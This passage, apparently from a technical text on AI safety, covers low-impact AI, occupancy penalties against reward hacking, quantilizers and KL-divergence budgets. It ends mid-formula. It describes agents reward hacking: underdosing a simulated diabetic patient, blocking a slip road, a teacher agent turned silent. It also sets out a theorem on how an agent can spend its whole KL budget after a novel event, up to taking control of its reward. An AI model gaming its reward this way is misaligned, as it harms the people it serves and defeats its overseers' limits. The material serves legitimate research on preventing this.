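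Some systems also have more than one attractor, and the starting state determines which one the system ends up in. Small pushes can then change the outcome permanently, but only near the boundary between starting states that lead to different attractors. If the boundary is smooth, pushes of size 0.01 can affect only about 1% of starting states. But boundaries are often *fractal*, with fine structure at every scale, so many more states lie close to them. In one example in the review by Boccaletti and colleagues, about half of all starting states led to the better of two attractors. Pushes of at most 0.01 to a parameter of 1.32 raised that share to about 70%.

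### Which differences in a distant future count

If any small act changes the weather months later, then an agent that acts even slightly differently from its reference will lead to a different world. An unmeasurably small change in the starting state would also change the reference's own future. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether an agent behaved well by comparing two distant futures in full detail.

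Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, ran into this problem when they tried to define an AI that pursues a goal without otherwise changing the world much. They give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of that, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could have changed the result of such a close election.

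Their solution is to compare the probabilities of outcomes in advance rather than the actual outcomes. Suppose we know the starting state of the tent map only to within a few millionths. The probability that the state will be within 0.01 of 0.55 after 20 steps is then about 2%, and a random nudge doesn't change that. If a controller that knows the state precisely chooses the nudge, the probability rises to nearly 100%. Comparing probabilities can therefore detect directed deviation without also picking up random deviation.

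The same act can therefore have a low or high impact depending on what the agent knows. If the AI could foresee that serving apricots at breakfast would lead to Alice's election, and served them for that reason, serving them would be a deliberate nudge. Armstrong and Levinstein regard limited foresight as an advantage because it helps separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones.

The comparison also needs a list of features. They propose millions or even billions of varied ones, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all the listed features match. In one version, the penalty for impact is

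$$R = \max_{w}\,\bigl|P(V_w \mid \text{AI on}) - P(V_w \mid \text{AI off})\bigr|,$$

where $V_w$ is the list of feature values in world $w$. The AI then maximises its goal minus a multiple of $R$. Leaving out details is essential here. If the description included whether the AI was on, no world could occur in both cases, and the KL divergence between the two sets of worlds would be infinite.

Even with good features, the choice of formula affects whether a large change is detected. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to go either way, and an AI forces 50 of them to "yes". Any particular combination of all 100 is still very improbable, so $R$, the largest difference in probability for any one combination, is only about $10^{-15}$. The total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all combinations, is almost 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention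 that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and this example suggests that a sum over many combinations would be safer.

Choosing the features is also difficult. The AI's own electricity use would reveal that it was on even if it did nothing important, while the whole county's use would hide this in ordinary variation. A list with gaps leaves room for large changes that affect nothing on it. Naiff and Goel (2023) review this line of work in *Low-impact agency* and conclude that a formal definition of low impact remains elusive, especially one that developers could build into an AI.

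Armstrong and Levinstein themselves point out that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, but say this only patches one problem and doesn't prove there are no others.

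## An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step

A controller steers a chaotic system by choosing each push to move it toward a target. An agent's deviations can also keep going in one direction without a target, when training rewards the same small departure at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues, who recommended comparing policies by occupancy, studied such a case in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

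A learned controller sets the patient's insulin doses. The *true reward* is a standard measure of the risk to the patient's health, but training uses a *proxy reward* that prioritizes keeping insulin costs low. The reference policy, called the *base policy*, imitates a conventional feedback controller tuned by the simulator's designers. A policy is *reward hacking* if it gets a higher proxy reward than the base policy but a lower true reward.

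The learned controller can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. Its doses stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far above the healthy range. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so each shortfall raises it. Suppose, as in the toy model of the two couriers, that each shortfall adds 1 milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) and that the body removes 1% of the excess per step. The excess then approaches 100 mg/dL. This would raise a patient's glucose from 110 to 210 mg/dL, while doctors usually aim to keep it below 180. Errors of the same size in random directions would typically leave glucose only about 7 mg/dL too high or too low.

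### Penalising actions and penalising occupancy

A common defence against reward hacking is to subtract a penalty for deviating from the base policy, weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the learner can freely exploit the proxy, and with a very large $\lambda$ it should copy the base policy.

The *action penalty* compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state that the learned policy visits, and averages the result over time:

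$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a divergence such as KL, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes this a per-step average instead of a total.

The *occupancy penalty* is $D(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})$, where $\mu$ is a policy's discounted occupancy measure. A controller that underdoses slightly and so keeps the patient's glucose at 300 mg/dL has a small action penalty. Its occupancy penalty is large because the base policy rarely lets glucose get that high.

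Laidlaw and colleagues used KL divergence at first and later added the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL when a policy spends time in states the base policy almost never reaches. Suppose the learned policy spends 10% of its time at dangerous glucose levels. If the base policy spends 1% of its time there, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.8 and the KL divergence is 0.14. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, while KL is still only 0.6. The penalty uses the square root of chi-squared, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

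### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

Action probabilities are easy to compare, because both policies are available as programs. Nobody can list the share of time spent in every possible state, however, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy penalty with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' data apart. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

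1. *Run both policies* and record the pairs of state and action that each one visits.
2. *Train the discriminator* to give high scores to the learned policy's pairs and low scores to the base policy's. With the loss function they use, the ideal score is $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}})$.
3. *Lower the reward* at each recorded step according to its score.
4. *Update the learned policy* on these altered rewards with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

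If the learned policy spends 4% of its time at a glucose reading of 300 and the base policy spends 0.2%, the ratio is 20 and the ideal score is $\ln 20$, or about 3. A KL penalty then subtracts about $3\lambda$ from the reward at each step with that reading, while a chi-squared penalty subtracts an amount proportional to $20-1$. The penalty applies when glucose is high, perhaps long after the doses that caused it, but reinforcement learning maximises the sum of later rewards, so it also discourages those doses.

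The algorithm caps the amount it subtracts because the score can become large enough to break training. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact log-ratios for states and found that the output approximated them well.

### Glucose, traffic and a pandemic

They also tested both penalties in two other simulators. In the traffic simulator, the learned policy controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway, and average speed is again the proxy for short commutes. The policy can exploit this by permanently stopping a car on the slip road. Motorway traffic then flows fast because nobody merges, while the commutes of the cars stuck behind keep getting longer. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the lockdown level, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of the policy's decisions.

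The table gives the median true reward. For policies that had to be trained, the median is over five training runs. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Best action penalty | −73.4 | −1.29 | −12.20 |
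| Best occupancy penalty | −47.5 | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the glucose simulator, training on the proxy alone raised the risk to about eight times that of the base policy. The best action penalty prevented this but did not improve on the base policy. The best occupancy penalty produced 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

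The gap is much smaller in traffic, where the two penalties achieved 73% and 84% of the possible improvement, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. A car that stops for good behaves very differently from a human driver at every step, so comparing actions may be enough to catch it. Figures in the first version of the paper fit this explanation. Laidlaw and colleagues divided their training runs into segments and measured how well each divergence separated the segments with reward hacking from the others. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen segment with hacking has a larger divergence than one without. In traffic, this chance was 98% for actions and 100% for occupancy, while in the glucose simulator it was 79% for actions and 99% for occupancy.

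In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the base policy. Training on the proxy without a penalty and stopping at the best moment did better, with a score of −9.18, but finding that moment requires knowing the true reward.

The table has the same weakness, since Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weights by looking at the true reward. In the first version, they also tried a rule that doesn't use the true reward. They increased the weight in steps and took the one at which the divergence dropped most. In traffic and the pandemic, this worked nearly as well for the occupancy penalty. In the glucose simulator, it gave −460 for the action penalty and −159 for the better of two occupancy penalties, both much worse than the base policy's −72.6. Too large a weight can also do harm. At five times the best chi-squared weight,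 the glucose score fell to −113, although a stronger penalty should in theory bring the policy closer to the base policy.

### Leaving a good state twice as often

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the action penalty can fail outside the glucose simulator too. For any penalty that depends on the average per-step divergence, there is an environment in which a policy can raise the penalised proxy reward and still do worse than the base policy. This holds for KL, chi-squared and a broad class of other divergences, with any weight on the penalty and any increasing function used to scale it.

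Their example has four states. A policy can never leave two of them, which are included only to make the proxy agree with the true reward often enough. Both rewards are $+1$ in one of these states and $-1$ in the other. The remaining two are a good state, with a true reward of $+1$ and a proxy reward of $-1$, and a bad state, where these values are reversed. A policy in the good state can stay there or move to the bad state, but it can't return.

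With a discount of 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 at each step. The altered policy leaves with probability 0.02. They act identically everywhere else. In the good state, the KL divergence between their actions is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}\approx 0.0039\text{ nats}.$$

Now look only at runs that begin in the good or the bad state. The base policy divides its discounted time equally between the two. The altered policy spends one third of its time in the good state and two thirds in the bad one. If the discount is closer to 1, the example makes both probabilities of leaving smaller but keeps one twice as large as the other:

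| Discount | Chance of leaving per step: base, altered | KL per step in the good state | Total discounted KL | Altered policy's share of time in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10%, 20% | 0.044 | 0.16 | 66.1% |
| 0.99 | 1%, 2% | 0.0039 | 0.13 | 66.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.00039 | 0.13 | 66.7% |

The total is for a run that starts in the good state. As the discount approaches 1, the per-step divergence goes to zero, but the altered policy still spends two thirds of its time in the bad state. If the correlation between the two rewards is 0.5, a KL action penalty would need a weight above about 250 at a discount of 0.99, and above about 2,600 at 0.999, to cancel the altered policy's advantage on the proxy. So any weight fixed in advance is too small for some horizon.

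The total KL, by contrast, stays near 0.13 nats because the altered policy spends more steps in the good state as the difference per step gets smaller. (Without discounting, the total is about 0.20 nats at leaving probabilities of 1% and 2%.) The theorem therefore shows that a penalty on the per-step average can fail, but it does not show the same for a limit on the total, such as a fixed KL budget for a whole run. A limit of 0.05 nats would rule out the altered policy at every discount in the table.

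A limit on the total also limits the change in occupancy. If we treat the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after each step, the occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state and action, and the total discounted KL is the divergence between whole runs. The run determines its last state and action, so by the data-processing inequality the occupancy KL is never larger than the total. In the example, the occupancy KL is about 0.06 nats at discounts of 0.99 and 0.999. An occupancy penalty can still be more useful than a limit on the total, because the total also counts differences in action that hardly affect how often the agent visits each state.

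### How occupancy limits the loss of true reward

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average true rewards of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. This holds for any such reward function, even one nobody has written down. The corresponding bound based on action probabilities is larger by a factor of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

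Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit that takes the quality of the proxy into account. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Let the gains be improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

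$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Under that policy, the proxy minus $r$ times the true reward is then uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy can raise the average of this difference by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from a gain in true reward.

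Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy gains 0.4 standard deviations on the proxy. If $\chi^2$ is 0.25, the square-root term is 0.3, and the true reward improves by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1 for the same gain, the square-root term is 0.6, and the true reward may fall by as much as 0.25 standard deviations. The guarantee applies only if the learned policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy visits.

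It also doesn't guarantee any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but the lower limit is never above zero. Maximising the limit in such an environment prevents reward hacking but may leave the learner with the base policy.

### Why the penalties coincide for generated text

Action penalties are standard in training chatbots and have often worked well there. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by showing that the two penalties are the same for text written in answer to a prompt.

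In the usual formulation, the prompt is the only state and the whole response is one action. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. The occupancy of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt. Dividing one policy's occupancy by the other's cancels the prompt probability and leaves the ratio of response probabilities. The same cancellation occurs in KL, chi-squared and similar divergences.

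If we instead treat each token as an action, the state is the text so far, which records every earlier action. The last state then contains the entire run, so replacing the run with its last state in the data-processing argument above loses no information. The occupancy KL therefore equals the total discounted KL, not the per-step average that the four-state example relies on.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once language models use tools or act over several turns. Their proof that the penalties are equal for tokens requires that each action has one definite result and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Random results alone don't make the penalties differ. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools return, the tools' probabilities cancel from the ratio and the penalties are still equal. They differ if the state is something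 outside the transcript, such as the files on a computer or an account balance. Many transcripts can lead to the same set of files, and a small change in the probability of one command can lead to a very different set.

Even for plain text, the choice of divergence may matter. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a proxy reward from a very small language model, and used a much larger language model for the true reward. The true reward was 16.9 with the best chi-squared weight and 16.8 with the best KL weight, compared with about 9 for the smallest weights. When another model compared the responses with the base model's, all five chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them had learned to exploit the proxy.

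A KL penalty doesn't always reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter model. The experiments covered training without a KL penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case.

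### When no penalty weight is right

An occupancy penalty is useful only if the desired policy stays closer to the reference than the hacking policy does, or earns enough reward to make up for its distance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this condition in four *gridworlds*, small simulated boards where an agent moves between squares.

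In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but pressing a cell at the bottom gives 5 unearned points. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell that costs points only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks score 10 points instead of −1.

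For each gridworld, they trained a reference policy in a version without the loophole, a hacking policy on the proxy reward and a desired policy on the true reward. They then asked whether any weight $\lambda$ would make the desired policy score higher than both of the others. Let $J$ be a policy's proxy reward and $D$ its occupancy divergence from the reference. The desired policy beats the reference only if

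$$\lambda<\frac{J_{\text{desired}}-J_{\text{reference}}}{D_{\text{desired}}}.$$

If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the desired one, the desired policy beats it only if

$$\lambda>\frac{J_{\text{hacking}}-J_{\text{desired}}}{D_{\text{hacking}}-D_{\text{desired}}}.$$

Suppose the reference earns 10 points, the desired policy 14 and the hacking policy 20. If the desired policy is at a distance of 2 from the reference and the hacking policy is at 6, any penalty weight between 1.5 and 2 makes the desired policy score highest. If the hacking policy is at a distance of only 3, no weight works, because it would have to be both below 2 and above 6.

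Opryshko and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. They also tried two ways of adding randomness to the policies, so that occupancies could overlap. *Softmax* policies choose actions with higher estimated value more often, and *mostly greedy* policies choose a random action 5% of the time and the best-rated action otherwise. The table shows how often a suitable weight existed.

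| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no weight worked for any seed. The test favored the penalty, since each seed could have its own weight and the desired policy was known in advance. But it compared three finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. A policy better than the reference but worse than the desired one might have scored highest. The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't guarantee the best possible policy either.

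The choice of reference policy also makes a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar tomato gridworld, with a sprinkler in place of the bucket, and their best occupancy penalty scored 9.17, compared with 6.33 for the best action penalty. But their base policy had trained on the true reward and then acted at random 10% of the time, so it was already close to the desired behaviour. In the first version's illustration, the desired and base policies both spend most of their time watering tomatoes, while the hacking policy mainly stays at the sprinkler. Yet the hacking policy is closer to the base policy in action KL than the desired policy is.

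Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Before an agent learns from a surprising experience, it forecasts how its policy would change, and it discards the experience if the new policy would score lower by its current estimates. The method did about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. But it needs initial data without reward hacking, and in Tomato Watering it also needed a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

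### States the discriminator misses

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) retested the occupancy penalty in the original environments and found that policies trained with it still visited some states and actions that the base policy never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. In theory, the discriminator's score there should be unlimited, but the original program updated the discriminator only a few times in each round of training, so its scores were too low. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the time policies spent in those states and actions.

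They also replaced the formula for the penalty. Their method assumes that the true reward could be any function with correlation $r$ to the proxy, and trains the policy for the worst of these. With both rewards rescaled as before, the worst-case gain is

$$r\times\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-(\text{proxy gain})^2}.$$

The subtraction under the second root removes the part of the change in occupancy that the proxy gain already accounts for. In the earlier example, with $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.4 and $\chi^2=0.25$, it raises the guaranteed true gain only from 0.125 to 0.14. Both formulas penalise changes in occupancy in much the same way.

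Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO in their tests, and competitive true rewards. Their method maximises the worst-case reward, so this comparison favours it. But they chose $r$ without using the true reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used it to choose their weight.

In the glucose and pandemic simulators, the better-trained discriminator detected no states or actions that were new relative to the base policy. Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed some, either because it still had too little training or because it can't recognise rare events.

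## A chatbot teacher with a fixed budget of deviation

In the four-state example, a penalty on the average per-step divergence failed, but a fixed limit on the total divergence over the whole run would have ruled out the altered policy. Chatbot developers have long used penalties and targets on the KL divergence of whole answers to keep a model near natural text while they train it for reward. A limit on the total restricts every outcome however long the run is, though it restricts rare outcomes only loosely.

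### What a KL budget allows

Take any event that a run either contains or doesn't, such as riding onto the motorway at least once. Let $q$ be its probability under the reference and $p$ its probability under the agent. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions can't exceed the divergence between whole runs. With a total budget of $K$ nats,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le K.$$

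An agent that deviates by 0.001 nats per step uses 1 nat over 1,000 steps. That is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5%. With 10 nats, the probability can reach about 76%.

| Probability under the reference | Limit with 0.1 nats | Limit with 1 nat | Limit with 10 nats | Nats needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 6.9 |
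| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 20.7 |

The limits fall slowly down each column because raising a rare event's probability from $q$ to $p$ takes a divergence of roughly $p\ln(p/q)$. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference adds only 6.9 to the logarithm. To keep a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand, the total divergence over the run would have to stay within about 0.006 nats, or 0.000006 nats per step over 1,000 steps.

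An agent that generates text can reach these limits. It has to produce texts with the event with probability $p$, and keep the reference's relative probabilities among texts with the event and among texts without it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how to turn such a distribution over whole texts into a policy that chooses one token at a time.

### Quantilizers

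Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in 2015. A *quantilizer* ranks the reference's possible choices by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, where $q$ is a setting, keeping their relative probabilities. It never makes any choice more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does. If the choices can cause harm that the score leaves out, the average harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference's. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that picking from the best tenth of choices causes at most ten times the reference's harm on average.

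A quantilizer limits rare events much more strictly than a KL budget does. If it picks from the best 37% of whole runs, its KL divergence from the reference is 1 nat, and it can make a one-in-a-million event at most 2.7 times as likely. Another policy with the same KL divergence could make that event 95,000 times as likely. KL averages the log-ratio over runs, so a policy can stay within the budget despite a huge ratio on a few of them, whereas the quantilizer caps the ratio for every run.

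The cap stays this tight only if the quantilizer chooses once for the whole run. With $q=0.9$, that single choice multiplies any event's probability by at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. If the agent instead drops the worst tenth of actions at each of 100 steps, the factor can reach $(1/0.9)^{100}$, or about 37,600. This is because the reference avoids those actions at all 100 steps in only about one of every 37,600 runs, while the step-by-step quantilizer always avoids them. An event that requires such a run and has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference would then have a probability of nearly 4%.

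Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, therefore treats whole policies as the choices in tasks with many steps. *Specification gaming* is another name for reward hacking. Carey collected human play in three simple games, kept the runs that scored best on a flawed reward, and trained networks to imitate them. In all three games, these quantilizers did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the flawed one. They were clearly better than networks that imitated all the runs only in Hopper, and only when they imitated the best 1%. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward, but the flawed reward measures how far it leans. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The networks copied a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theory.

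The guarantee also depends on the effects the score leaves out not being very good, though they can be very bad. *When to use quantilization* points out that if they can be both, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The reference's average may then look acceptable because great benefits offset great harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms without the benefits.

Choosing among whole policies requires predicting how each would turn out. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for problems with finitely many states and known dynamics. A more basic difficulty is that some useful results are rare. If the reference policy cures a disease in one run in a million, an agent that reliably cures it must make those runs a million times as likely, and a quantilizer that allows this also allows the same increase for harmful runs.

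### The silent teacher

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested what an agent does with a fixed KL budget. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, before any training for reward.

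The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't get it to work here. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They instead gave the agent a budget for the whole episode. At each token, the agent chose what share of the remaining budget to use, and the program adjusted the agent's probabilities to match. The final budget was 10 or 20 nats, an average of 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

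With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many fit into one episode. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies, which again used budget essentially only once. With 10 nats, it had too little budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

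A made-up example shows why later silences add less deviation. The reference gives an empty line a probability of 1% at first, then 10%, 50% and 90% as the pattern becomes clearer, so forcing the first four silences adds 4.6, 2.3, 0.7 and 0.1 nats. If the probability then stays at 99%, fifty more silences add only half a nat in total. The per-step deviation is tiny for most of the conversation, even though the whole is nothing like an ordinary lesson.

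Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first one named. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

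They then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. With 10 nats, the share of empty replies stayed about the same. With 20 nats it rose, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. An agent with 20 nats for 512 tokens was silent more often than one with 10 nats for 256, although both had the same average divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

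The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent learned to earn much less reward, so the agents don't always find this strategy. The reference was also a plain text predictor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reference for chatbots is often a model already trained on good example answers. Such a model would probably assign a lower probability to a silent teacher, so the switch would use more of the budget.

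### Why new situations weaken the limit

Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about an ideal imitator. It watches trusted people act and considers every possible computer program as an explanation of their behaviour. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations count for more. Programs that predict badly then lose weight. The imitator's probabilities are the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. An agent then maximises an imperfect reward while staying close to the imitator.

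1. Pick an event that has never happened before. It might be the first time that the agent is about to send an email to the White House.
2. Give every program a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The twin needs some number of extra bits, $\Delta$, to describe the event, the reward and the search for good actions.
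3. Each twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of its original. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can change this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the twins therefore hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. The imitator then gives any sequence of later actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. The KL divergence between them is at most $\Delta\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats per extra bit.

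This limit doesn't depend on how many steps remain. The agent can copy the imitator until something new happens, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget to switch to a different policy. It can do this even if the people being imitated would never have acted that way. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because an agent might earn nearly the maximum reward by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from interfering.

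More training data doesn't help much. It makes some events familiar, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe, but the paper proves that the length of the shortest such description eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem in practice, since new road conditions keep turning up even after enormous amounts of recorded driving.

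How much budget the agent needs depends on $\Delta$. A budget of 20 nats allows about 29 extra bits, and a program that searches for good actions is far longer than that in any ordinary programming language, so the theorem doesn't predict that 20 nats are enough for a takeover. It shows that the necessary budget is fixed, so a small average per step doesn't guarantee protection over an agent's whole lifetime. Real language models also aren't ideal imitators. The experiment supports only part of the argument, namely that an imitator assigns simple patterns enough probability for an agent to exploit them, even if people rarely behave that way.

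### Close to the imitation, far from the person

The theorem depends on a difference between the imitator and the people it imitates. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and infinitely far from each other. Suppose the experienced courier never rides onto the motorway, but an imitation of the courier gives that turn a probability of 0.1% at each junction, because the recordings can't rule it out. Averaged over the courier's rides, the divergence is only 0.001 nats per junction. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the courier, and it rides onto the motorway in 63% of thousand-junction rides.

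Training an imitator reduces the divergence averaged over the person's behaviour, which hardly changes if the imitator gives a little probability to things the person never does. A reward-seeking agent can look for exactly those things. The teacher experiment is probably an example. An agent that always follows a strategy the reference follows one time in 22,000 diverges from it by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human text Mixtral had learned to imitate, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral.

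Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation of them. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

### An imitator that asks for help

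As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen had developed with other colleagues in 2022. It keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the *lowest* probability it has under any of them. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

| Explanation | Straight on | Left | Motorway |
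|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Cautious imitator | 95% | 2% | 0% |

In this example, the imitator asks for help 3% of the time. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent therefore diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the person, so a budget that limits its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. For example, if the person never takes the motorway, an agent within that budget can't take it either.

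The set of plausible explanations must be large enough to include the true one with high probability, and a larger set means more requests for help. The 2022 work proves that the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time is finite. Requests therefore become rarer, but not necessarily quickly. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

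Nobody can run this imitator, because it has to consider too many explanations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same explanation. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent an agent from using abilities that people lack.

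### Penalties and rare, enormous rewards

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot then trains to maximise the predicted reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, gives the policy that does this best:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

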